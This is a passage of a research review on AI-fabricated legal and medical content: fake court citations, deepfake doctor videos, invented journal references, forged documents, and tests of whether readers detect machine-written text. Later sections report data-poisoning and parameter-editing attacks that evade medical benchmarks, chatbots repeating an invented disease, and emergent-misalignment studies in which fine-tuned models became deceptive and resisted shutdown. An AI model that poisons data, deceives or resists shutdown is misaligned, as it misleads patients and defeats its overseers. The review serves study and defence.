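The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026) calls this material AI-generated but does not identify a tool or cite an admission. The lawyer who brought the appeal said only that it was "probably" AI-generated. The bank said that its lawyers had not cited the judgments and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. Mixing real citations with invented paragraphs is typical of an LLM, and no more ordinary explanation is obvious, but the use of AI is still an inference. By contrast, a trial judge in Vijayawada, whose order in a property dispute also cited judgments nobody could find, acknowledged using an AI tool for the first time, according to the Indian legal site ApniLaw.

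In all three main cases, at least one person whose job involved reading the false authorities failed to catch them. Each citation took only minutes to look up, but lawyers and judges tend to assume that someone else has already checked. The Supreme Court of India acknowledged this when it wrote that courts "implicitly trust lawyers" who cite precedents.

### Videos of doctors who never said it

In medicine, the most obviously deliberate material is on social media. *Deepfake 'doctors'* (2026), by the law firm CMS, reports that the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found hundreds of videos in which AI-generated "doctors" described fictional conditions and recommended supplements that had no medical evidence behind them. Some of the videos used the likeness of David Taylor-Robinson, a University of Liverpool professor who specialises in children's health. They presented him as an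 expert on women's health and showed him warning about "thermometer leg", a made-up side effect of the menopause.

This could hardly have happened by accident, since someone had to choose a real doctor, alter the footage and attach the result to a product. The evidence of AI use is also fairly good, because Taylor-Robinson can say that he never spoke the words. It is less clear whether a person or an LLM wrote the scripts, though the imitation of a trusted face probably mattered more to viewers than the wording. The figure of "hundreds" counts videos, so it doesn't show how many people watched them, bought the supplements or delayed proper treatment.

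### References to articles that do not exist

Medical journals have a similar problem to the courts, and researchers have measured it on a much larger scale. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, describes an audit of almost 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. For each reference with a number from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, software compared the title in the paper with PubMed's title for that number. An LLM then set aside differences that looked like abbreviations or copying mistakes. The software searched four databases for the remaining references and counted a reference as fabricated only if none of them contained it.

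A software check of 97.1 million references found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries without knowing the software's verdict. Their judgments put its precision, the share of flagged references that were actually fabricated, at 91 per cent. The team did not measure how many fabrications the software missed.

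Topaz and colleagues' count probably missed a great many fake references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that papers in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical articles, contained 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone. That is about twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years.

The two teams counted differently. Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23 per cent of references without a PubMed number. An article that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so they may have left out many invented references. They also confirmed each case individually. Zhao and colleagues counted all the references whose titles they could not find in any database, including Google Scholar. Some references had always failed this test because of odd formatting or obscure sources, so the team measured the failure rate before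 LLMs became common and treated only the increase since then as hallucination. This method can estimate a total but does not identify which references are false. Topaz and colleagues' count is a reliable minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably closer to the real scale. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) also mentions an estimate by *Nature* that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid AI-generated references.

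Neither audit could observe the authors' intentions. Topaz and colleagues list three possible causes: uncritical use of AI, intentional misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that produce papers for sale. Practical Neurology notes that the analysis could not determine which was responsible.

Zhao and colleagues offer indirect evidence about intent. If paper mills were the main cause, a small number of papers would probably be full of invented references. But in PubMed Central, the share of papers in which at least half the references had no match rose by only 0.018 percentage points, while the share in which up to a tenth had no match rose by 1.43 points. This looks more like many authors each accepting a few bad LLM suggestions. On the physics and computing archive arXiv, papers whose wording showed more signs of LLM use also had more hallucinated references.

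*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial LLMs, and its results help explain how the invented references get in. The models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for them, and all the invented references came after an explicit request to cite. An author who writes a paragraph and then asks a chatbot for supporting literature is making that request. This is poor practice, but it doesn't require an intent to deceive.

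Some papers are harder to explain in this way. In one article that the *Lancet* team examined, 18 of the 30 references were fake, according to *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, one of the institutions involved. An author who had read even a few of the sources would have noticed. The article could have come from a paper mill or from somebody who let an LLM write most of it, and we can't tell which from the reference list alone.

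False references tend to stay in a paper once they are there. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted before journal review) to their published versions and found that 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references were still present. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the papers in it. Some of the fabricated references had already spread to other articles and to systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatment.

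### Invented papers and datasets

Wholly fabricated papers and invented patient data would be more dangerous than a false reference, because they can supply the evidence for a treatment. They are also much harder to count, because patient records are confidential, so an auditor has nothing to check a table of blood pressures against. A paper can contain an entirely false dataset even if all its references are genuine.

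The reference audits are therefore a poor measure of how much research is invented. They would miss a careful fraud with real citations and would flag an honest study whose author got two references from a chatbot. The best-known example of invented medical research from this period was a test in which researchers made up a disease called bixonimania to see whether AI systems would repeat it.

### Where carelessness becomes deceit

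In court cases, the best evidence of intent usually comes after someone has pointed out the error, when a lawyer can no longer claim to be unaware of it. In a 2023 Colorado case, a lawyer discovered before a hearing that his citations were false, said nothing to the court, and then wrongly blamed an intern. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon found that lawyers had deleted fake cases from a document but kept the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up. Vaquill AI, which describes both cases, reports that the Oregon court imposed a total of $110,204, the largest figure in the American data for cases involving lawyers.

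In a similar dispute in Delaware, the defendants reported that a brief contained invented quotations, and the opposing lawyer admitted the next day to having revised it with an AI tool. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the corrected version only removed the quotation marks and kept the same inaccurate descriptions of the cases. This may have been a hurried fix or a way to keep a false argument.

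Other cases are clearly accidental. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that did not exist, and the error came from the research service Bloomberg Law. The court refused to impose sanctions because it found neither recklessness nor bad faith, according to an earlier version of Charlotin's database. The lawyer had more reason to trust a well-known professional service than people have to trust a chatbot.

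An English criminal case doesn't fit neatly into either group. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it to write a victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime has affected someone. The officer asked for the highest possible sentence and for a text that would make a judge weep, Bot Mutiny reports. The statement was based on real interviews, so its facts may have been accurate. But it was supposed to be the mother's own account, and the officer intended to influence the court with emotional language she had not used. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place and condemned how the officer had prepared the statement.

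### Forged documents

The cases closest to ordinary fraud involve documents that someone invented from the start. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, collects news of such cases in its AI incidents monitor. The monitor's summaries are AI-generated, so they are useful for finding cases but weak as evidence about what happened.

The best documented deception of a court comes from South Korea. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bank Documents Used in Fraud and Court Deception* (2026) reports that a 27-year-old man forged bank balance certificates and other documents, which convinced investors that he had money and persuaded a judge not to order his detention. The fraud came to about 320 million won. DL News reports that prosecutors in Busan discovered the forgery only when they asked his bank about the account, which held less than two US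 cents. In a statement reproduced by MEXC, a prosecution official said that the images were AI-generated and too good to spot with the naked eye. The deception is well established, but the claim that he used AI rests on the official's word, which is stronger evidence than a reporter's guess but weaker than a published forensic examination. The documents were financial, although they affected a legal decision.

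A case from the Turkish city of Batman is closer to the forged court orders that people worry about. Fraudsters sent someone fake court documents over WhatsApp and threatened them with prison unless they paid 30,000 lira. The victim's lawyer recognised the fraud before the victim paid, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Court Documents Used in Fraud Attempt in Batman, Turkey* (2026). The summary attributes the documents to AI and deepfake technology but gives no evidence. Fraudsters could forge a court letter with a word processor long before chatbots existed, so the fake documents alone don't show that AI was used.

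The proof of AI use is much stronger in a rental dispute in the Chinese province of Hubei. The OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Submitted in Chinese Court Case* (2025) reports that a claimant's representative submitted fake photographs that still carried the visible mark of an AI image generator. The judge noticed, rejected the evidence and reprimanded the representative. A forger who had cropped out the mark would have been harder to catch.

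None of the three cases involved an invented judgment or a false patient record. The nearest legal equivalent may still be the second filing in Mata, where lawyers gave the court full copies of opinions that ChatGPT had written. But Castel found that they had deliberately avoided the truth, which is different from setting out to forge a judgment.

### How far the records can be trusted on intent

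Carelessness explains most of the court cases on record, but nobody has calculated a reliable percentage. Charlotin's database has no field for intent. The 116 professional sanctions that Vaquill AI counted don't measure intent either, because courts punish lawyers for failing to check citations as well as for lying about them.

Accidental errors are also overrepresented in the records. A database of hallucinations collects mistakes by AI systems, whereas prosecutors would treat a forged court order as fraud and might never mention the software. Accidental errors are also easier to find, because a lawyer who believes a citation is real has no reason to hide it, and anyone can discover that the case is missing from the law reports. Someone who fabricates a document on purpose can choose a kind that outsiders cannot check, such as a confidential medical record. UNC Law Library notes that the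 public sees only the instances in which somebody got caught and a court wrote about it.

Accidents are far more common than deliberate fabrication among the cases courts have reported, and probably among the false references in medical journals. The true number of deliberate cases could be considerably higher than the few on record, but it cannot be estimated from the existing counts.

### Whether anyone used a specialised pipeline

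Nobody in the cases described here built a domain-adaptation pipeline to produce false content. The known tools are mostly ordinary chatbots. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that lawyers and self-represented litigants who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots. Pfefferkorn found that the tool was named in 34 of her 114 cases, and 18 of those 34 involved ChatGPT.

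Tools made for lawyers do appear in the records. Vaquill AI counted roughly 30 to 40 of them among the 117 American entries that involved lawyers and named a tool. The Quebec arbitrator said he had used one, and the Supreme Court of India mentions an English case in which an internal AI program at the law firm Pinsent Masons invented a quotation from a statute. A junior lawyer accepted the quotation without checking it, and the judge found no deliberate dishonesty. Many such products look up legal documents before answering but can still hallucinate, at rates of 17 to 33 per cent in a 2025 study that UNC Law Library cites. Their developers may well have adapted the underlying models with synthetic data, but nobody had set these products up to deceive. People used them for research and trusted them too much.

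About four in five of the American entries involving lawyers do not identify the tool used, so a specialised model could have produced some of the false text. But none of the reported cases required one, since a general chatbot can invent a plausible precedent or reference on request.

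## What happens when false medical or legal text reaches other AI systems?

AI systems often accept false medical text and repeat it to users. The text can reach them through training data, documents a system looks up to answer a question, or material a user pastes into a conversation. Researchers have tested all three routes in medicine, nearly always with falsehoods they created themselves. There are only a few related experiments in law.

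### How the text gets in

False text in training data changes the model itself. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of web pages that goes back to 2007. Training on a false page slightly alters the model's parameters, and any effect reaches everyone who uses the model once the developer has finished training and released it, which takes time. The effect is hard to undo, because deleting the page doesn't remove what the model has learned from it.

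Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they search the web or a private collection of documents and base their answers on what they find. A false page can affect such a chatbot as soon as the search engine lists it, even if the claim was not in the model's training data. Once the page is gone, the chatbot can no longer find it, although copies may remain elsewhere.

Text that a user pastes into a chat with a model affects only that conversation. Hospital software that summarises patient records also gives text to a model, but it does so automatically and for every patient, so a single false sentence in a record could appear in every later summary of that record.

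It is often impossible to tell from a chatbot's answer which route a falsehood took. This matters for the best-known experiment on the subject.

### The invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, noticed that few of her students understood where LLMs get their information. She decided to show them by inventing a disease and following it through the system, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She called the disease bixonimania, and it supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids after too much exposure to blue light from screens.

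In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints about the disease, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. She had consulted doctors and patients about how to limit harm. The preprints contained many clues for human readers that the disease was fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his listed university doesn't exist. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and credited part of the funding to the Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*. At least one preprint stated outright that the entire paper was made up. The disease's name was also a clue, because doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions, not eye complaints.

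Chatbots were soon describing the disease as real, although Osmanovic Thunström had expected some filter to keep the preprints out. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were to direct questions about bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

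When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms of bixonimania to the chatbot, it first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It mentioned the invented disease only after she had ruled out the more likely explanations and said she spent a lot of time in front of a screen.

The dates suggest that retrieval explains at least the earliest answers, although Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment mainly as a lesson about training data. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024, the first preprint on 26 April and the second in May. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, so a chatbot that described the disease in April had probably found it by searching the web. Copilot could have produced its remark without any information about bixonimania, by treating the disease named in the question as real. Gemini's answer included the supposed cause, blue light, so it must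 have come from the planted text unless the user had mentioned blue light first. The later answers could have come from either training or retrieval, and Osmanovic Thunström mentions both.

It probably helped that the word was new. A search for "bixonimania" in 2024 could return little except the team's own texts, whereas a search for a false claim about measles also returns thousands of accurate pages. The experiment therefore shows that a few pages can be enough to fool a chatbot when nothing contradicts them, but not that they could overturn what it says about a well-known disease. It also doesn't show how often chatbots were fooled, because the published accounts describe individual answers and don't give a success rate for a fixed set of questions.

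### From a preprint to a journal

The disease also appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*, in November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes at a hospital in India. It cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition of this kind.

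*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), states that the editors lost confidence in the accuracy and origin of the work because it had three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision. The notice doesn't mention AI. A chatbot may have suggested the reference to the fictitious disease, but the authors could also have found the preprint with an ordinary search and cited it without reading it.

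The article had been available for 16 months by then. Osmanovic Thunström says that it made the disease more credible to LLMs, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it by name. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared the chatbots' answers before and after the article came out. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (Malkoç, 2026) uses the term "synthetic chorus effect" for a related danger, in which someone quickly fabricates many sources that seem to confirm each other independently. The framework is a proposal that still needs testing. Bixonimania had only two blog posts and two preprints behind it until the journal article added a genuine source that the team had not planned.

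The preprint server has since taken both papers down. Several chatbots began to correct themselves after *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026, though others had still been suggesting the disease that year to people who described the symptoms. These corrections are weak evidence that the models have become better at judging sources, because the web now has a Wikipedia page and many articles explaining that bixonimania is a hoax, and a chatbot can get the right answer by repeating them. A better test would use another invented disease that no journalist had written about.

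### One false sentence in a patient's notes

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, ran a much larger test of text supplied with the question, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. The test covered 20 LLMs and 3.4 million prompts, according to a commentary from the same journal reproduced in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions only nine models and more than a million prompts, but other detailed accounts of the paper agree with the larger figures.

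The team used three kinds of material. The first was real discharge notes from a research database of hospital records. Two physicians had added one false recommendation to each note. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. A patient who did this instead of going to an emergency department could die. The second kind was 140 health myths that physicians had picked from more than 760 social media posts. The third was 300 short clinical scenarios containing misleading claims.

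The instructions in the basic version of the test asked the models to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a detailed summary of the paper. HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that the models still accepted the false content in 50,108 of 158,000 basic prompts, or 31.7 per cent. The rate was 46.1 per cent for the discharge notes and 8.9 per cent for the social media myths.

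Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that for these models it matters less whether a claim is correct "than how it is written". The large gap between hospital notes and social media seems to support this, but the two sets contained different falsehoods. The social media posts contained popular myths that many websites have debunked, and a model may have learned from those sites. The hospital notes contained new recommendations written by physicians, which nobody had debunked, and each one sat inside a long and otherwise accurate document. The short clinical scenarios are also evidence against a simple explanation based on style, because the models rarely accepted their false claims even though they too used clinical language. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to put the same claim into a hospital note and a Reddit post.

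Another part of the study provides better evidence that authority matters. The team presented the same false claims with ten kinds of bad argument, most of which made the models more careful or had no significant effect. Telling the models that many people supported a claim lowered acceptance to 11.9 per cent. But telling them that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed it, or that ignoring it could have serious consequences, raised acceptance. The claims stayed the same, so the difference must come from the framing. The appeal to a senior clinician had little effect on acceptance of the social media myths, perhaps because the models could already identify those as false.

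Acceptance rates also varied widely between models. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that GPT-4o accepted 10.6 per cent of the false statements, the best usable result, while the small model Gemma-3-4b-it accepted more than 60 per cent. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45 per cent on average, and those with over 30 billion usually stayed below 25 per cent. A medical model called MediPhi scored zero, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. The measure counts only the falsehoods a model accepts, so a model that rejected every recommendation, including the correct ones, would also score zero.

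Models specially trained for medicine did consistently worse than general ones. Size may partly explain this, since many openly available medical models are small. Training on clinical text may also teach a model to continue such text fluently without teaching it to object to false claims. The study wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 may catch far more of these errors. But they may not resist authority as well, since even recent models deferred to the false official record in Shah and colleagues' experiment.

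In an earlier study, *Multi model assurance analysis* (2025), several of the same Mount Sinai researchers put fabricated details into clinical prompts without asking the models to look for them, and counted how often the models repeated or elaborated on them. The best model, again GPT-4o, did so 53 per cent of the time. More careful instructions reduced this to 23 per cent, but adjusting the randomness of the output made no significant difference. Mount Sinai warns in *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that a single misleading phrase can lead to a confident but entirely wrong answer.

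Together, the two studies suggest that LLMs can't be relied on to catch forged or altered medical records. If an insurer used one to summarise a claimant's file, the summary might well repeat a false recommendation. But the researchers altered genuine notes and didn't test entirely false records. They also didn't follow what happened after the errors, so it is unclear how many a doctor would have noticed before they affected a patient.

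### Small amounts of false training data

Researchers studying the training route have to train models on data they have deliberately corrupted. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* with the Pile, a public text collection that many developers have used. They replaced 0.001 per cent of the training tokens, or one in every 100,000, with medical misinformation. An AI system had written the false text, according to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the project was based. This makes it one of the few experiments in which researchers generated medical misinformation with AI and then trained a new model on it.

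The corrupted models were more likely to produce harmful medical statements. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) put the increase at 4.8 per cent in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the obstacles to using LLMs in hospitals. The increase is modest, but the amount of false text was also tiny. Because the prompts were meant to provoke harmful answers, the figure does not estimate how often an ordinary patient would receive bad advice.

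The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers use to evaluate medical LLMs, probably because these benchmarks cover a great deal of medicine with a limited number of questions. A model that has learned something false about one vaccine can still answer nearly all of them correctly, so a hospital that chose a model by its benchmark score would have no warning of the problem. Alber and colleagues had more success detecting it when they compared the models' answers with a knowledge graph, a structured database of medical relationships.

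To poison a commercial model, someone would first have to get false text into its training data. Artsi and colleagues report that about 27 per cent of the medical concepts in the Pile came from unmoderated web sources, so the opportunity exists. Developers filter their data, and a commercial model's training data may differ a good deal from the Pile. But Graf and colleagues' planted product claims survived data cleaning, which suggests that cleaning offers limited protection against fluent falsehoods. Nobody appears to have documented anyone poisoning a commercial model with false medical text to harm patients. The closest case is the planted pages about bixonimania, whose creators wanted to expose the weakness.

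False text can also corrupt the reference works that AI systems use. Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether a malicious person could use an LLM to generate text that distorts knowledge graphs in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*. Software builds many of these graphs from published medical literature, and researchers use them to check discoveries and look for new ideas. A graph that automatically adds information from new papers would be a weaker safeguard than one that experts maintain, because a false paper could both mislead a model and corrupt the graph meant to check it.

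### Changing a finished model

An older line of research altered the model directly instead of its training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changed about 1.1 per cent of a model's parameters to make it associate a medical term with something false. They tested this on 1,025 false biomedical statements. The altered models became much more likely to complete a sentence with the false information, even when the researchers reworded the sentence. One model altered to link a blood pressure drug with high blood sugar also described the drug as a diabetes treatment in several other contexts.

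As in the experiment by Alber and colleagues, general tests showed nothing unusual. The altered models predicted ordinary text as well as before. In a separate test, the researchers altered an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with false statements linked to questions based on the American medical licensing exam. The model then changed 36 per cent of its answers to those questions.

The danger Han and colleagues describe comes from the way people share open models. A hospital may download one so that patient data never leaves the building, and may have no way to know whether someone altered the model before uploading it. Altering a model requires far more technical skill than publishing a false preprint, and affects only people who use that copy. It also doesn't require much synthetic text, so a generation pipeline would add little.

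False text can also reach a model through its fine-tuning data. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) examined the effects of mixing malicious examples into the data for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. A developer who downloads a synthetic medical dataset and only spot-checks it is in a similar situation.

### Models that learned bad advice on purpose

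AI safety researchers have built datasets of false medical and legal advice to study emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans.

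Other researchers soon found that bad advice misaligns models as effectively as bad code does. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned separate models on LLM-written examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. These models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40 per cent of the time, and their answers were almost always coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

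*Thought Crime* (2025), by Chua, Betley and colleagues, is one of the few works to include law. The researchers made three datasets of harmful advice, on medicine, law and security, and used them to fine-tune models that reason step by step before answering. The models became deceptive in other areas and sometimes resisted being shut down. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, reports the same kind of spread after training on incorrect advice about health, law and several other subjects. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

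These datasets are deliberately false, specialised and machine-made, like the content described in warnings about synthetic data. But nobody made them to deceive patients or clients, and the researchers measured only their effect on models.

Emergent misalignment would be a problem for someone trying to build a medical chatbot that covertly gives dangerous advice, because a chatbot that also praises tyranny in response to an unrelated question will attract attention. Alber and colleagues found that corrupted models passed their tests, but their experiment differed in two ways from those that produced emergent misalignment. They mixed a trace of misinformation into an enormous collection of ordinary text, whereas the fine-tuning datasets consisted entirely of bad advice. They also tested their models on medical benchmarks, which measure knowledge and would not show whether a model had become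 hostile.

Synthetic documents like those of Slocum and colleagues seem to raise this problem less directly, because they were meant to make a model mistaken, not malicious. A mistaken model can be harder to recognise, because it may treat the false claims as true. Since the method worked less well on claims that contradict basic knowledge, it should be easier to mislead a model about a rare drug interaction than about whether smoking causes cancer.

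### The thinner evidence on law

Law has no equivalent of the large medical experiments. No one appears to have trained a model on a collection of court decisions that included a known share of invented ones, or added a false paragraph to thousands of real judgments to test how many LLMs would flag it. Research on emergent misalignment has used legal advice datasets to show that models can learn bad legal advice, but those studies mainly measured how the models behaved in other areas. Evidence on the other two routes comes from a few incidents and from experiments on other kinds of document.

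False cases have entered the sources that legal AI tools search. Westlaw and Lexis briefly carried the text of the invented Varghese decision, and an AI research assistant that drew on either service could have found it then, though there is no report that one did. Like the bixonimania preprints on their academic server, the false text appeared in a source that there was good reason to trust.

Rulings that rely on false authorities are probably a greater problem, because they look like ordinary rulings. Before the Supreme Court of India checked the citations in the insolvency case, an AI tool searching tribunal decisions could have found two official documents that agreed with each other. The murder case in Georgia raises another difficulty. The wording of an order doesn't change when a higher court cancels it, so a retrieval system needs a second document to detect the cancellation. A court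 database that hadn't yet recorded a reversal could mislead a model much as the false record did in Shah and colleagues' experiment, although nobody seems to have tested this with judgments.

Lawyers also paste documents into chatbots, for example to summarize the other side's brief. If the brief cites an invented case, the summary may present it as established law. Given the Mount Sinai results, this is likely enough to worry about. But a brief is supposed to cite a source for each statement of law, and a tool with access to a case database can look that source up, whereas a recommendation in a discharge note often has no reference.

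Genuine sources don't discuss an invented case, or an invented disease, until someone exposes it. A chatbot that searches for Varghese today will probably find reports that the case is fake, because it is famous for being fake. If a chatbot searches for an invented case that no one has exposed, it may find only the documents that cite it.

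## Can readers recognise machine-written medical and legal text?

Doctors often do little better than chance at telling short medical texts written by current AI models from those written by their colleagues. Students, lay readers and experts have done better in some experiments. Nearly all the evidence comes from medicine, and most of it concerns who wrote a text, not whether the text is true. Only a few studies have tested whether readers believe false advice, and none seems to have tested whether lawyers or judges can recognise machine-written documents.

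### Clinical notes from a specialised model

*A Study of Generative Large Language Model for Medical Research and Healthcare* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test with GatorTronGPT, a model the team had trained on medical text. Of the 277 billion words in its training data, 82 billion came from de-identified patient records at University of Florida Health. The team mixed 30 paragraphs written by the model with 30 written by the health system's physicians. An endocrinologist and a cardiologist then labelled each one as AI or human.

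On average, the two doctors were right 49.2 per cent of the time. They identified 61.7 per cent of their colleagues' paragraphs but only 36.7 per cent of the synthetic ones, because both answered "human" most of the time. They gave that answer for 63.3 per cent of the synthetic paragraphs, slightly more often than for the real ones.

A detailed history of a woman with a lung nodule who played golf once a week fooled both doctors. They both recognised a long list of diagnoses as machine-written; it included bipolar disorder twice and put fentanyl, a strong opioid, next to varicose veins. Two readers are too few to represent doctors in general, and a single paragraph comes with no other notes that it could contradict. Still, a specialised model could already write convincing clinical prose in 2023.

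### The 2026 urology study

In *Confidence without consensus?* (October 2026), Hack, Resnik and colleagues reported a better-controlled test with newer models. They took 15 urology papers published in 2025 or 2026 and removed the titles, authors and journal names. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a new abstract for every paper, with instructions not to add findings or numbers. With the published abstracts, this made 60, four for each paper, so readers couldn't use differences between the underlying studies as a clue.

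Eight urologists, seven of them still in specialist training, read all 60 abstracts. They labelled each one "human", "AI" or "unsure", and rated their own confidence and the abstract's quality and credibility. Of their 480 judgments, 14 were "unsure". In the rest, they recognised AI abstracts 49.3 per cent of the time and human ones 62.4 per cent, and were right in about 53 per cent of cases overall. Three quarters of the abstracts came from AI, so a reader who answered "AI" every time would have been right in 75 per cent of cases.

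The results differed between models:

| Writer | Identified correctly (%) | Judged human (%) | Quality, out of 5 | Numbers per abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 62.4 | 62.4 | 3.52 | 29.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 3.48 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9 | 49.1 | 3.50 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8 | 43.2 | 3.21 | 65.8 |

The urologists judged Claude's abstracts to be human-written almost as often as the real ones. GPT-5.5's abstracts were the easiest to recognise and the only ones rated significantly lower in quality than the human-written abstracts. Hack and colleagues suggest that they seemed mechanical because they contained about twice as many numbers as the others. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly among the models and human authors.

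Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The urologists were right 61 per cent of the time when they felt extremely confident, but just under half the time at the next two confidence levels, which covered most of their judgments. They also agreed about which abstracts were machine-written no more than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa was −0.009, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A journal editor would therefore have gained little by asking a second urologist or trusting the most confident one.

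The study is small, and the results for individual models are fragile. When the researchers left out one urologist, who had given nine of the 14 "unsure" answers, the differences between human abstracts and those by GPT-5.5 and Gemini became statistically significant. Length could have helped readers identify human abstracts, which ranged from 135 to 572 words, while the AI ones ranged only from 241 to 377. But some of the published authors may have used AI to polish their abstracts, which would have made the two groups harder to tell apart.

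### Why other studies get different results

Readers in earlier studies sometimes did much better. Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, tested the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. Four members of the research team correctly identified 68 per cent of its abstracts as generated and 86 per cent of the originals as real. In *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, eight experts judged abstracts of basic research and were right 84 to 100 per cent of the time. But in an otolaryngology study that Hack also led, similar in design to the urology study, 20 clinicians scored only 44.7 per cent.

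Better models probably explain part of the difference, but the models also had different tasks. Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT only a paper's title and journal, so it had to invent the results, and the readers found its abstracts vague. The models in the urology study had the paper's full text. Results can also differ greatly between models in the same study. In Hack, Attal and colleagues' *Blinded by the Bot*, which tested longer review articles, reviewers mistook half of the GPT-4.0 manuscripts for human work but recognised 86 per cent of those by Gemini. An overall detection rate for "AI text" therefore depends on which models the researchers chose, and it can go out of date when a company releases a new one.

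The type of text also matters. In the study of basic research abstracts, the experts were right every time about abstracts without subheadings, but 84 per cent of the time about those with four. That comparison involved only eight readers. A fixed format may leave less room for personal style. If so, discharge summaries, which follow a strict layout, could be especially hard to judge.

In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play patients with breathing problems so that medical students could practise interviews. Fifty psychology undergraduates then read 20 dialogues, half with GPT-4o and half with a doctor playing the patient. They correctly identified 81.2 per cent of the human dialogues and 42 per cent of the machine ones.

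The students judged 58 per cent of the machine dialogues human, compared with 81 per cent of the human ones. They did notice a difference, so the researchers' conclusion that the virtual patients were often indistinguishable from people is too strong. Half of the students had received a hint that computers tend to write more formally, repeat fewer words and avoid fillers such as "um". Those students recognised 51.7 per cent of the machine dialogues, compared with 32.2 per cent for students without the hint. Training might therefore help readers, but perhaps not for long, since developers can make the text less tidy. The NHS England pipeline already adds abbreviations and typing errors to its synthetic notes.

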